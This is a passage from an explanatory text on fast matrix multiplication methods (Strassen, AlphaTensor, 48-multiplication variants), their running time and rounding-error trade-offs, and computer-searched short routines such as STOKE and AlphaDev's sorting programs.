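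The number of multiplications determines the exponent, and the other operations affect only the constant factor. Strassen's method has r = 7, k = 2 and q = 18, so s = 6 and the leading term is 7n^2.8074.

Mathematicians have also reduced the constant. According to *Fast and accurate subcubic matrix multiplication* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025), Winograd reduced the 18 additions to 15 in 1970. In 2017 Elaye Karstadt and Oded Schwartz reduced them to 12 by first converting the matrices to coordinates in which the formulas are simpler. The conversion takes on the order of n² log n operations, which is negligible for large n.

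The same ideas apply to the methods with 48 multiplications. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, give a version designed to reduce rounding error, which uses 284 other operations, and a version in different coordinates, which uses only 6.

| Method | Multiplications | Other operations per step | Leading term |
|---|---|---|---|
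| Schoolbook, 2×2 | 8 | 4 | 2n³ |
| Strassen | 7 | 18 | 7n^2.8074 |
| Winograd's variant | 7 | 15 | 6n^2.8074 |
| Karstadt and Schwartz | 7 | 12, after conversion | 5n^2.8074 |
| First rational 4×4 version | 48 | 230 | 8.1875n^2.7925 |
| More accurate 4×4 version | 48 | 284 | 9.875n^2.7925 |
| 4×4 version in other coordinates | 48 | 6, after conversion | 7n^2.7925 |

The figure for the first rational version is uncertain. Dumas and colleagues quote 8.1875 in their 2026 paper, but a revision of the original paper, dated two days earlier, gives 347/32, or about 10.84.

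The exponents differ by only log₄(49/48), about 0.0149, so small differences in the constants matter a great deal. Going by leading terms alone, the version with constant 7 needs fewer operations than Winograd's variant once

n > (7/6)^(1/0.0149), or about 32,000.

Against Karstadt and Schwartz's constant of 5, the same calculation puts the crossover at about 6.7 billion. One matrix of that size would fill about 180 billion gigabytes in single precision. The versions with larger constants do worse, with crossovers against Winograd's variant at about 1.2 billion for a constant of 8.1875 and about 350 trillion for 9.875.

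Even the figure of 32,000 is too kind. The version with constant 7 first turns every 16 entries into 47 numbers, and the conversions cost on the order of n^2.777 operations, which is hardly less than the main term. If we include them, using the operation counts that Dumas and colleagues give, the total is

7n^2.7925 + 3.06n^2.777 − 9.06n²

At n = 32,000, the middle term adds more than a third to the first term. This moves the crossover with Winograd's variant from n = 32,000 to roughly n = 800 billion.

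All this assumes that the recursion continues down to single numbers. Practical programs stop much earlier and multiply the remaining blocks by the schoolbook method, which changes the comparison. Suppose we apply either the version with 284 other operations once or Winograd's variant twice, and then use the schoolbook method for the blocks, which have m = n/4 rows. Winograd's variant needs 49 block products and the equivalent of 165 block additions. The newer method needs one fewer block product but 119 more operations on blocks. Avoiding that product saves 2m³ − m² arithmetic operations, while the extra block operations add 119m², so the newer method uses fewer operations in total when m exceeds 60, which means n above 240.

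Saving one more multiplication, as AlphaEvolve did, can therefore reduce the total arithmetic for matrices of ordinary size, but by at most 1/49, or about 2%. The reduction is worthwhile only if the 119 extra block operations take little time.

### What the clock measures

An operation count gives every operation the same weight, but on a modern chip, fetching numbers from memory often takes longer than calculating with them. Multiplying two blocks of 2,048 rows each by the schoolbook method takes about 17 billion operations. The chip has to read two blocks and write one, so it performs well over 1,000 operations for each number it moves, in the ideal case where it fetches each number only once. Adding the same two blocks moves just as many numbers but takes only one operation for every three of them, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

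Applying Strassen's method twice to matrices with 8,192 rows produces 49 products of blocks with 2,048 rows, plus the equivalent of 198 additions of blocks that size. The additions are about 0.1% of the arithmetic, but if the chip does them one at a time, they move about four times as much data as the products require.

A compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, can reduce this traffic by fusing operations. Adding four blocks in three separate steps means reading six blocks and writing three. If the compiler fuses the steps into a single pass, the chip reads four blocks and writes one. The compiler may also be able to merge an addition into the multiplication next to it. A method with more additions can therefore run faster than one with fewer, if its additions are easier to fuse.

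Fawzi and colleagues tested whether AlphaTensor could find such methods. They kept the reward of −1 per move and added a second reward at the end of each successful game, based on how long the method took to multiply two matrices of 8,192 rows on a particular chip. Each method divided the matrices into 4×4 grids of blocks. They did not apply the methods recursively, so the chip's ordinary routine multiplied the blocks, which had 2,048 rows each. They ran the experiment on an Nvidia V100, a graphics processor, and on a TPU v2, a Google chip for machine learning.

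The extra reward was 5 × (ratio − 0.8), where the ratio is the running time of Strassen's method applied twice divided by that of the new method. Raising the ratio by 0.2 therefore added as much reward as saving one multiplication. Fawzi and colleagues switched this reward on only after the agent had learned to find methods with few multiplications, because its earlier methods were too slow to be worth timing.

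Measuring running time was much harder than counting operations. When the researchers timed a single AlphaTensor method in the usual way on many V100s, its apparent advantage over Strassen's ranged from 4% to 11.6%, mainly because the processors change their clock speed as they run. They reduced the noise by timing Strassen's method alongside every candidate and taking the median ratio, using up to 17 machines for the most promising ones. For the final results, they fixed the V100's clock speed and repeated the comparison 200 times.

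AlphaTensor found methods that ran faster on both chips than Strassen's method applied twice, even though they used the same 49 multiplications and more additions. A search that scored total operations would have ranked them below Strassen's. Fawzi and colleagues attribute the speedup to the compiler's ability to group, or fuse, the operations efficiently.

On the V100, Strassen's method applied twice was about 4.2% faster than the standard routine. On the TPU v2, Fawzi and colleagues report speed-ups over the standard routine at several matrix sizes. These include speed-ups for a second method that AlphaTensor found, which they timed on larger matrices.

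| Rows in each matrix | Strassen's method, applied twice | AlphaTensor, timed at 8,192 | AlphaTensor, timed at 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 6.6% | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| 16,384 | 7.2% | 11.2% | 13.5% |
| 20,480 | 8.4% | 13.9% | 15.8% |

Using 49 block products instead of 64 would give a speed-up of about 31% if nothing else took any time. Strassen's method achieved about a fifth of that on the TPU v2 at 8,192 rows, and AlphaTensor's about a third. The number of multiplications was thus a useful guide to speed, in that all these methods beat the schoolbook one, but most of the theoretical gain was lost.

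The advantage also depends on the conditions in which the agent earned its reward. In the table, each AlphaTensor method outperforms the other at the size on which Fawzi and colleagues timed it. When they ran each chip's method on the other chip, it gained less than the method tailored to that chip. The V100 and the TPU v2 both date from 2017, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the same methods would gain on current hardware.

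Even the measured running times exclude the time spent moving the matrices onto the V100, cutting them into blocks and reassembling the result. Fawzi and colleagues argue that most users perform several multiplications for each transfer, and that careful programming makes the cutting and reassembly take almost no time. Both points are reasonable, but someone who multiplies one pair of matrices with the code as tested would have to wait for all three steps.

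However, they relied on an automatic compiler and say that hand-written code could often do better, so the percentages may understate what these methods can achieve. The day after the AlphaTensor paper appeared, Brown (2022) recalled on the mailing list of the matrix software BLIS that earlier work on ordinary processors had gained more than 10% from Strassen's method alone. He couldn't tell whether the smaller gains on Google's chips came from the hardware or the implementation.

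## Fewer multiplications and rounding error

Strassen's formulas are exact identities, so with whole numbers or fractions they give the same answer as the schoolbook method. But most programs that multiply large matrices use floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds after nearly every operation. The two methods then give slightly different answers, and their multiplication counts don't show which is more accurate.

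A floating-point number is written in scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. In double precision, the usual format for scientific work, it has 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones, and an exponent that sets its scale. This format can represent 1 and 10⁻²⁰ to about 16 digits each, but their sum would need 21, so the computer rounds it to 1. Demmel, Dumitriu and colleagues (2006), in *Fast matrix multiplication is stable*, use the standard model of rounding. In this model, the computed result of each addition, subtraction or multiplication is the exact result times 1 + θ, where θ is at most a small constant ε in size. In double precision ε is 2⁻⁵³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶.

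A single rounding error is harmless in most calculations. Rounding errors matter more when two big numbers cancel and leave a small one, because the errors in the big numbers remain. In double precision, (10⁻²⁰ − 1) + 1 gives 0, while 10⁻²⁰ + (−1 + 1) gives 10⁻²⁰.

Strassen's formula for c₁₂ groups its terms in the first of these ways:

c₁₂ = p₃ + p₅ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

Suppose that a₁₁ = 1, a₁₂ = 0, b₁₂ = 10⁻²⁰ and b₂₂ = 1.

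| Step | Exact value | Double precision |
|---|---|---|
| p₃ = 1 × (10⁻²⁰ − 1) | −1 + 10⁻²⁰ | −1 |
| p₅ = (1 + 0) × 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c₁₂ = p₃ + p₅ | 10⁻²⁰ | 0 |

The schoolbook formula, a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, gives the correct answer, 10⁻²⁰ + 0 = 10⁻²⁰. Strassen's method loses every digit of it. The method still correctly passes an exact check of its coefficients, because the unwanted term a₁₁b₂₂ cancels. On a computer, however, b₁₂ has already been lost to rounding by the time that term cancels.

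### The growth factor

The growth factor is a number that summarises how vulnerable a method is to such errors. To calculate it for one entry of C, take each product that contributes to the entry. Add up the sizes of the coefficients in its left factor, ignoring signs, do the same for its right factor, and multiply the two sums together and by the size of the product's own coefficient. Then add the results for all the products. In terms of the lists u, v and w, the growth factor of the whole method is the largest of these totals:

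E = max over k of Σᵣ |wₖ⁽ʳ⁾| × (Σᵢ |uᵢ⁽ʳ⁾|) × (Σⱼ |vⱼ⁽ʳ⁾|)

For Strassen's c₁₁ = p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇, the calculation is short.

| Product | Left factor | Right factor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| p₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | | 12 |

The total for c₂₂ is also 12, and the totals for c₁₂ and c₂₁ are 4. The schoolbook method has a total of 2 for every entry. If no entry of A or B is larger than 1, the true c₁₁ is at most 2, but the sizes of the terms that Strassen's method adds and subtracts to get it can add up to 12. The rounding errors are proportional to the sizes of those terms rather than to the size of c₁₁.

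Each level of recursion multiplies the growth factor by 12 again, so applying Strassen's method twice gives 144. Ballard, Benson and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the numerical stability of fast matrix multiplication*, who call E the stability factor, turn it into a guarantee. If a method cuts n × n matrices into k × k blocks, does so for L levels and then uses the schoolbook method, the error in any entry is at most about

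(n/kᴸ + QL) × (n/kᴸ) × Eᴸ × ε × (largest entry of A) × (largest entry of B)

where Q is a small number that depends on how many terms the method adds together. For matrices with 8,192 rows and no entry larger than 1, this gives 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ for two levels of Strassen's method in double precision. The corresponding bound for the schoolbook method is 7.5 × 10⁻⁹, about nine times smaller. These are worst cases, and real errors are usually much smaller.

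AlphaTensor earned no reward for accuracy, but Fawzi and colleagues afterwards calculated E for its 4×4 methods with 49 multiplications. The values ranged from 136 to 1,046, compared with 144 for Strassen's method applied twice, all using Ballard and colleagues' definition. (Fawzi and colleagues also report a "growth factor" of between 220 and 547, but this is a different quantity, from work by Dai and Lim.) By E, AlphaTensor's best method was slightly better than Strassen's. Its worst had an E about seven times as high as Strassen's, although the game gave all of AlphaTensor's 49-multiplication methods the same score for multiplications.

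Accuracy did influence the design in one place. AlphaTensor often played its game in changed coordinates, and Fawzi and colleagues restricted the coordinate changes it could use so that the methods it found would remain numerically stable when converted back to the original coordinates.

People can also reduce the growth factor by hand without adding a multiplication. Ballard and colleagues describe an improvement by D'Alberto for two levels of Strassen's method. In the ordinary version, a part of the answer with a total of 12 at one level can also have a total of 12 at the next, so the combined total can be up to 12 × 12 = 144. For three of the seven block products, p₁, p₃ and p₄, the improved version swaps the left and right halves of the second factor before multiplying, then swaps the halves of the result back. This exchanges the positions of the 12s and the 4s in those three products.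 In c₁₁, the swapped products p₁ and p₄ contribute 4 + 2 = 6, and the unswapped p₅ and p₇ also contribute 6. Every part of c₁₁ then has a total of 6 × 12 + 6 × 4 = 96.

The rational methods with 48 multiplications can be compared on the same scale, because Dumas and colleagues use the same formula when they measure a matrix by its largest entry.

| Method for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Growth factor |
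|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 64 | 4 |
| Strassen's, twice, with swapped halves | 49 | 96 |
| AlphaTensor's | 49 | 136 to 1,046 |
| Strassen's, twice | 49 | 144 |
| More accurate rational version (2026) | 48 | 148 |
| First rational version (2025) | 48 | 288 |
| Winograd's variant, twice | 49 | 324 |

Counting additions as well wouldn't solve the problem. Winograd's variant needs fewer additions than Strassen's original method, but its growth factor is more than twice as high after two levels.

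The growth factor is also only a proxy for the actual errors. Ballard and colleagues tested how good a proxy it is on methods for multiplying a 4×2 matrix by a 2×3 matrix. They found 479 methods with 20 multiplications, and none had all three of the fewest nonzero coefficients, the smallest Q and the smallest E. They ran four of the methods on 100 pairs of random matrices from each of two distributions, with up to six levels of recursion, and compared the results with quadruple-precision calculations.

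The method with E = 132 was clearly less accurate than the three with E between 32 and 34, but among those three the growth factor predicted accuracy poorly. When the entries were random numbers between 0 and 1, the method with E = 32 had larger errors than the one with E = 34, even though its Q was also smaller. When the entries ranged from −1 to 1, the three were almost equally accurate. A growth factor several times as high is therefore a useful warning of larger errors, but a difference of a few per cent means little.

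### Searching among equivalent methods

A change of coordinates leaves the number of multiplications the same, but it can make the growth factor as large as one likes. For any number t, the formula

c₁₁ = a₁₁(b₁₁ − t b₂₁) + (a₁₂ + t a₁₁)b₂₁

is a correct version of the schoolbook formula with two multiplications, and its total is 2 + 2t. With t = 1,000, that is 2,002 instead of 2. The number of multiplications therefore puts no upper limit on rounding error, although nobody would choose this formula on purpose.

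Dumas and colleagues used the same freedom to improve accuracy. Starting from their first rational version of AlphaEvolve's method, they considered every method that a change of coordinates can produce. All of these use 48 multiplications, so the team could focus the search on rounding error.

Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic had already developed the approach for smaller methods in *Towards automated generation of fast and accurate algorithms for recursive matrix multiplication* (2025), which first reduces an error bound by minimising a growth factor. For the 4×4 search, they minimised a smoother variant of E, which replaces each sum of sizes with the square root of a sum of squares and adds up the contributions of all 48 products. Its value fell from about 210 for the first rational version to about 155, the lowest that any change of coordinates can achieve.

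The method at that minimum might still need many operations. But rotations and reflections leave a sum of squares unchanged, so Dumas and colleagues could apply them without losing the accuracy they had gained. They tried random sequences of simple reflections and looked for versions with more zero coefficients, which usually need fewer additions. The version they chose needs 256 additions and subtractions and 28 multiplications or divisions by 2 or 4, which is 54 more operations than they count for the first rational version.

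### Why the ranking depends on the measure

The new version is no better than Strassen's method applied twice (148 against 144) when the input matrices are measured by their largest entries. Dumas and colleagues describe the new version as the most accurate fast method currently known, but they measure the input matrices by the square root of the sum of the squares of all their entries.

The choice of measure changes the bound on a sum of several entries. For example, half the sum of four entries, (b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄)/2, can be as large as 2 if all we know is that no entry exceeds 1. If the squares of the entries add up to at most 1, it cannot exceed 1. The second measure therefore favors methods that spread small coefficients over many entries, and the 2026 version uses half-sums of this kind.

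The growth factor under the second measure uses the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients in each factor, instead of the sum of their sizes. Strassen's c₁₁ then totals 2 + √2 + √2 + 2, or about 6.83. Applying the method twice gives 46.6, compared with 38.2 for the first rational version and 25.5 for the new one. The first rational version is better than Strassen's method on this measure, though it is twice as bad on the first measure.

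The same reversal occurs with 2×2 matrices. Measured by largest entries, Strassen's algorithm has a growth factor of 12, which under some assumptions is the lowest possible with seven multiplications. A variant that Dumas and colleagues published in 2024 has a higher growth factor by that measure, 17.5, but on the second measure its growth factor is 5.97, lower than Strassen's 6.83.

Each growth factor belongs to a valid bound, so neither ranking is wrong. To see which is more useful in practice, Dumas and colleagues multiplied random matrices with normally distributed entries and recorded the largest error in any entry of the result. The methods ranked as the second measure predicted, and the new version was almost always among the most accurate. A likely reason is that the first measure allows for all the terms in a sum reaching their maximum with the same sign. This rarely happens with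 random entries, and a sum of k terms typically grows like √k instead of k.

This is good evidence for matrices whose entries are all roughly the same size, but weak evidence for matrices that mix entries near 1 with entries near 10⁻²⁰, where Strassen's formula for c₁₂ failed completely.

### Two standards of accuracy

Whether that failure counts as an error depends on the standard. Numerical analysts use two main error bounds for matrix multiplication, which Demmel and colleagues compare in their 2026 paper on accuracy tests. In both bounds, f(n) is a function that grows no faster than some power of n.

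The *entrywise* bound limits the error in each entry of C separately:

|error in cᵢⱼ| ≤ f(n) × ε × (|aᵢ₁||b₁ⱼ| + |aᵢ₂||b₂ⱼ| + … + |aᵢₙ||bₙⱼ|)

The *normwise* bound sets a single limit for the whole matrix:

largest error in C ≤ f(n) × ε × (largest entry of A) × (largest entry of B)

In the example, the sum in the entrywise bound is 1 × 10⁻²⁰ + 0 × 1 = 10⁻²⁰, so the bound allows an error of around 10⁻³⁶. The error from Strassen's method is 10⁻²⁰, about 10¹⁶ times that limit. If the largest entries of both matrices are 1, the normwise bound allows an error of around 10⁻¹⁶, and the error from Strassen's method is well within that.

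The schoolbook method meets both bounds for every pair of matrices, and Miller proved in 1975 that no faster method does. As Demmel, Dumitriu and colleagues state the theorem, any algorithm that satisfies the entrywise bound must perform at least n³ arithmetic operations. Ballard and colleagues add that an algorithm that uses even one level of a fast method no longer satisfies that bound.

A fast method saves multiplications by forming products with extra terms that don't belong in the entry, such as a₁₁b₂₂ in the formula for c₁₂, and relying on other products to cancel them. Someone who chooses the matrices can make an extra term far larger than the terms that do belong. Using more digits doesn't prevent this error for more extreme matrices. Quadruple precision, with about 34 decimal digits, would give the right answer in the example, but not if b₁₂ were 10⁻⁴⁰.

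A designer can't solve this problem by adding entrywise accuracy as a requirement and searching again. The checker would then reject every method that beats n³, including all those with 47, 48 or 49 multiplications, so a search for fast methods has to accept a weaker standard of accuracy.

### Who can use the weaker standard

Demmel, Dumitriu and colleagues showed that fast methods can always meet the normwise bound. Their proof covers any method that cuts n×n matrices into k×k grids of blocks, forms products of combinations of blocks and repeats the process. Each level multiplies the possible error by at most a constant g, and there are logₖ n levels. The total factor is therefore at most g^(logₖ n) = n^(logₖ g), so the bound grows only as a power of n.

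The result extends to methods nobody has written down. The exponent ω is the smallest power of n that describes how the number of operations must grow. Demmel, Dumitriu and colleagues proved that, for any margin η above zero, some method uses on the order of n^(ω+η) operations and satisfies the normwise bound. Theoretical progress on the exponent therefore cannot lead only to methods that are too unstable to use, at least by this definition of stability.

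They also argue that the power of n in the error bound has little effect on the amount of computation, because extra digits can compensate for it. If the bound grows like nᶜ, the computer needs about c × log₂ n extra binary digits to reach a given accuracy. For Strassen's method, with recursion down to single numbers, c is about 3.585, compared with 2 in the simple bound for the schoolbook method. When n = 8,192, log₂ n is 13, so Strassen's method needs about 21 more binary digits than the schoolbook method in the worst case. Even with simple methods, arithmetic on b-digit numbers takes at most about b² steps, so the extra work grows much more slowly than any power of n.

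This argument settles the theoretical question, but chips offer only a few fixed formats, so a user can't add 21 digits for a proportional increase in computing time. Demmel and colleagues describe a large and growing speed gap between low-precision matrix hardware and traditional higher-precision routines. Moving up to the next format could add far more time than a fast method saves, since the measured savings are often around 10%.

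The normwise bound is enough for many users. Demmel and colleagues write that it suffices for the standard error analysis of LU and QR decompositions, which programs use to solve linear equations and fit models to data. The survey *Computational Complexity and Numerical Stability of Linear Problems* (2009) reports that nearly all the standard operations on dense matrices, including inversion, can be done stably and, for large matrices, essentially as fast as matrix multiplication.

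A normwise error bound is less useful than an entrywise one when the entries of a matrix have very different scales. Suppose one column of a table records lengths and somebody changes its unit from metres to kilometres. With entrywise accuracy, the choice of unit doesn't affect the relative accuracy of an LU or QR decomposition. Demmel and colleagues warn that the normwise bound doesn't preserve this property. The normwise bound also gives no useful guarantee to someone who needs the small entries themselves, such as tiny probabilities.

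Rounding error doesn't affect people who multiply matrices of whole numbers or fractions exactly, so for them all correct methods with 48 multiplications are equally accurate. Everyone else has to decide how much accuracy to trade for speed. Ballard and colleagues write that fast methods go unused even where they would run faster, because their error bounds are slightly weaker, but argue that the loss of accuracy in typical use is not prohibitive. Practical programs use only a few levels of recursion, so the growth factor compounds only a few times.

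### Changing coordinates and scaling

The methods that save additions by first converting the matrices to other coordinates might have been less accurate, because the conversions also require additions, each with a rounding error.

*Alternative basis matrix multiplication is fast and stable* (Schwartz, Toledo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error bounds of these methods grow at the same rate as those of ordinary fast methods. In experiments by Dumas and colleagues, the alternative basis version of their accurate 4×4 method used fewer operations and had similar accuracy to the original.

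Schwartz and colleagues also found that diagonal scaling, an older remedy for rounding error, works as well for these methods as for ordinary ones. The idea goes back to 1970, when Brent gave the first error analysis of Strassen's method in *Algorithms for Matrix Multiplication* and found that scaling was essential. Before multiplying, the computer rescales the rows and columns so that their largest entries have similar sizes, and it reverses the scaling afterwards. This takes on the order of n² operations, few compared with the multiplication, and scaling by powers of 2 adds no rounding errors.

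Ballard and colleagues give an example in which every entry of A is 1, both entries in the first column of B are a tiny number z, and both entries in the second column are 1. The correct c₁₁ is 2z. If z is 10⁻²⁰, Strassen's method computes p₁ = 2, p₄ = 0, p₅ = 2 and p₇ = 0, and returns 2 + 0 − 2 + 0 = 0. *Outside scaling* divides each row of A and each column of B by its largest entry, so every entry of B becomes 1. Strassen's method then returns 2, and multiplying by z gives the correct value, 2z.

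With outside scaling, the error bound for cᵢⱼ depends on the largest entries in row i of A and column j of B, instead of the largest entries anywhere in the two matrices. This bound is stronger than the normwise bound but weaker than the entrywise one. *Inside scaling* multiplies each column of A by a number and divides the matching row of B by the same number, so that the largest entries of the column and row are equal in size. Programs can alternate between the two kinds of scaling to improve the bound further.

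Miller's theorem still applies with either kind of scaling. In the example with b₁₂ = 10⁻²⁰ and a₁₂ = 0, suppose every other entry of the two matrices is 1. The largest entry in each row and column is then already 1, so neither kind of scaling changes the matrices, and Strassen's method still returns 0 for c₁₂.

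## Faster small routines and the speed of whole systems

Large programs use short routines for many jobs that they repeat millions of times, such as multiplying small blocks of numbers or sorting three to five numbers. People have used computers to search for faster routines of this kind since the 1980s. They need to know whether a new routine always gives the same answers as the old one, and whether it makes the programs that use it noticeably faster.

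An ordinary compiler improves code by applying rules that people wrote. A superoptimiser instead searches through possible machine programs for the shortest or fastest one that does the same job. Massalin introduced the idea in 1987. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) says that Massalin's system went through programs in order of length and stopped at the first one that agreed with the original on a set of test cases. It could handle up to 12 instructions, but only by choosing from 10 to 15 kinds of instruction, while the 64-bit x86 processors found in many PCs and servers have nearly 400. *Superoptimization of WebAssembly Bytecode* (2020) describes Massalin's equivalence test as fast and probabilistic, so a wrong program could pass if no test case exposed it.

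STOKE, the system that Schkufza and colleagues built, makes random changes to a program and scores each version by combining the number of wrong bits in its output with an estimate of its running time. It always accepts a change that lowers the score and sometimes accepts one that raises it, so the search doesn't get stuck. A theorem prover can establish whether two programs agree on every input, but it ran well under 100 such checks per second, while STOKE could run almost 500,000 test cases per second. STOKE therefore sends a program to the prover only after the program passes all the tests (32 by default). If the prover finds an input on which the two programs differ, STOKE adds that input to the tests.

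The number of wrong bits is sometimes a poor proxy for how close a program is to being correct. Suppose the task is to round a number up to the next power of two. The right answer has a single 1 in binary, so a program that always returns 0 is wrong by only one bit on each test, even though it ignores its input. The prover would reject it, but the search could waste a lot of time on programs like it.

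To save time, the prover treats 64-bit multiplication as an unknown function that always gives the same output for the same inputs. Two programs that agree for every such function also agree for real multiplication, so this shortcut can make the prover reject a correct program but not accept a wrong one. The prover's guarantee also assumes that programs address the stack, an area of memory, in a simple way.

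STOKE also handles speed in two stages. During the search, it adds up the average time each instruction takes. At the end, it runs the best candidates and ranks them by actual running time. Schkufza and colleagues found that the sums predicted running time well, except for programs in which the processor could run unusually many or few instructions at once. For one multiplication routine from the encryption library OpenSSL, STOKE found a version that was 16 lines shorter than the one a standard compiler produced at its highest optimization setting, and 1.6 times as fast.

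### The instruction that AlphaDev removed

AlphaDev starts with an empty program, and each move in its game adds one instruction. Most instructions copy a number between memory and a register (a storage slot inside the processor), compare two registers, or copy one register to another only if the last comparison came out a certain way. After each move, AlphaDev runs the unfinished program on the test inputs to measure how correct its outputs are.

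AlphaDev rarely measured latency (the time a program takes to run), even in the runs that scored programs on latency instead of length. Part of its neural network learned to predict latency, and Mankowitz and colleagues timed fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. AlphaDev explored at most 12 million programs per task, so they timed no more than about 240 for each task.

The best human program for sorting three numbers uses a network of three comparators. Each comparator takes four instructions: a copy to a spare register, a comparison and two conditional copies. With three instructions to load the numbers and three to store them, the program has 18 instructions, and AlphaDev found one with 17.

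To see where the saving comes from, suppose registers A, B and C hold the numbers a, b and c, and the first comparator has already ensured that b ≤ c. The other two comparators can work like this, with S as the spare register.

| Instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| Copy C to S | S = c |
| Compare A with C | |
| If A was larger, copy A to C | C = max(a, c) |
| If A was smaller, copy A to S | S = min(a, c) |
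| Copy S to A (AlphaDev leaves this out) | A = min(a, c) |
| Compare S with B | |
| If S was at least as large, copy B to A | A = min(a, b, c) |
| If S was at least as large, copy S to B | B = max(min(a, c), b) |

Without the fifth instruction, A still holds a at the last comparison. If S is at least as large as B, the next instruction overwrites A with b, the smallest number, so it doesn't matter what A held before. If S is smaller than B, then min(a, c) is less than b. Since b is at most c, the minimum must be a, which A already holds.

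### Which tests prove that a program sorts

The last two instructions must also copy when S equals the value it is compared with. If they copied only when S was strictly larger, the shortened program would still sort any three different numbers, but it would turn 2, 1, 1 into 2, 1, 2.

AlphaDev's test catches this because it includes ties. Three numbers can arrive in 13 different orders when ties are allowed, up from six without them. A program that only compares and copies its inputs can respond only to their order, so passing all 13 tests is an exact check that it will sort any three numbers.

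Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, search for the same kind of program but test only the orders without ties. They argue that this is enough because the programs contain no constants, so the particular numbers don't matter. The faulty program above is a counterexample, because it uses only instructions they allow and passes all six tests. Their lower limits on length still hold, because every correct program has to pass those tests too. They found that sorting three numbers takes at least 11 instructions, not counting loads and stores, and sorting four takes at least 20. They ruled out 19 with a two-week search.

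Six numbers can be ordered in 4,683 ways if ties are allowed, and the count grows quickly with more numbers. Mankowitz and colleagues cut the tests for six numbers to 64 by proving a version of the lemma about zeros and ones for what they call assembly sorting networks. Ullrich and Hack write that the lemma doesn't apply when comparing and moving are separate instructions.

It doesn't hold for every program of that kind. Suppose a program finds the largest of a, b and c by starting with a, replacing it with b if b > a, and then replacing the result with c if c > a. This gives the right answer for all eight inputs made of zeros and ones, because c can exceed a only if c is 1, the largest possible value. But for 1, 3, 2 it gives 2 instead of 3. A theorem that justifies the shorter test therefore has to restrict how the program is built.

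AlphaDev also found a faster version of VarInt, a routine that decodes whole numbers stored in a compact format. The new version took about a third of the time of the existing one, but the test covered only 80 inputs chosen to represent common uses, not every possible input. The new version could therefore fail on untested inputs, as code in the matrix contest crashed on untested sizes.

Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that AlphaDev could, in theory, also search for hash functions, which have no single right answer to test against. A hash function turns a key, such as a name, into a position in a table, so that a program can find a record without searching the whole table. When two keys get the same position, they collide, and the program has to do extra work to tell them apart. A function that used only the first letter of a name would be very fast, but Ann and Alice would collide. The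 designers would have to decide how many collisions to accept for a given gain in speed. A computer can count the collisions exactly for any list of keys, but that count may be a poor guide to how many there will be when new keys are added.

### Does a shorter program run faster?

For routines that sort a fixed number of items, AlphaDev's score used program length instead of latency. To check whether length was a reasonable substitute, Mankowitz and colleagues generated correct programs of different lengths, timed them and calculated the correlation between length and latency. A correlation of 1 means latency rises with length in a straight line, 0 means there is no linear relationship, and a negative value means longer programs tend to be faster.

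| Task | Correlation between length and latency |
|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3 | 1.00 |
| Sort exactly 4 | 1.00 |
| Sort exactly 5 | 0.98 |
| Sort exactly 6 | 0.99 |
| Sort exactly 7 | 0.98 |
| Sort up to 3 | 0.65 |
| Sort up to 4 | −0.02 |
| Sort up to 5 | −0.68 |

Programs in the last three rows have to branch, meaning they jump to different instructions depending on how many numbers they are given. A run uses only some of the instructions, so a program's total length is a poor guide to its running time. Mankowitz and colleagues therefore also scored latency for these tasks. In a programming contest problem, AlphaDev's solution had 29 instructions, compared with 13 in the human one, but took about 12% less time because it replaced multiplications with additions and subtractions.

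Even a correlation of 1.00 doesn't guarantee that the shortest program is the fastest. In *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, Neri (2023) wrote a plain three-number sort that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, and found that it ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's. The ratio varied with both the chip and the compiler. On the same AMD processor, it was 1.07 with one compiler and 1.25 with another.

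The kind of instruction AlphaDev removed may be part of the explanation. Ullrich and Hack point out that modern processors copy between registers by relabelling the registers, without using their arithmetic units. The copies still take up space in the instruction cache and time in the decoder, but removing one saves less than removing a typical instruction.

Neri also found programs that sort three numbers with 14 and 15 instructions, although Mankowitz and colleagues had reported a brute-force proof that none shorter than 17 exists. The 14-instruction program contains a loop. The 15-instruction program has no branches and uses the comparison results to look up where each number belongs. Neri's programs are compatible with the proof if the brute-force search covered only AlphaDev's limited set of instructions. Ullrich and Hack's minimum of 11, plus six loads and stores, also gives 17 for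 programs restricted to that set, but 17 is not the minimum when programs can use all of the processor's instructions.

Their search found a shortest program to sort three numbers in 97 milliseconds on an ordinary computer, while AlphaDev took six minutes on Google's specialised chips. They could also list all 5,602 shortest programs that passed their tests. Since these all had the same score for length, they proposed timing them all and picking the fastest.

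Other engineers changed the method. mimicry's *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023) describes routines that work out where each number should go and then move them all at once. Some use vector instructions, which act on several numbers at a time. The vector version for three numbers has only nine instructions and took 13–41% less time than AlphaDev's on three of the four chip designs tested. On the fourth, AMD's Zen+, it was 9% slower, because that chip is especially slow at loading and storing three numbers with instructions designed for four. The vector version for four numbers was faster than the one for three on every chip, though it does more work.

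### From five numbers to 262,144

Mankowitz and colleagues translated AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four and five numbers into C++, and the maintainers of libc++, a widely used C++ standard library, accepted them. For five numbers, the researchers chose a 43-instruction program over AlphaDev's shortest, 42-instruction one because it led to more efficient C++. They report improvements of up to 70% for five numbers and about 1.7% for more than 250,000. The second figure matches their results for 32-bit whole numbers on an ARM processor.

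| Numbers to sort | Old time per number (ns) | New time per number (ns) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
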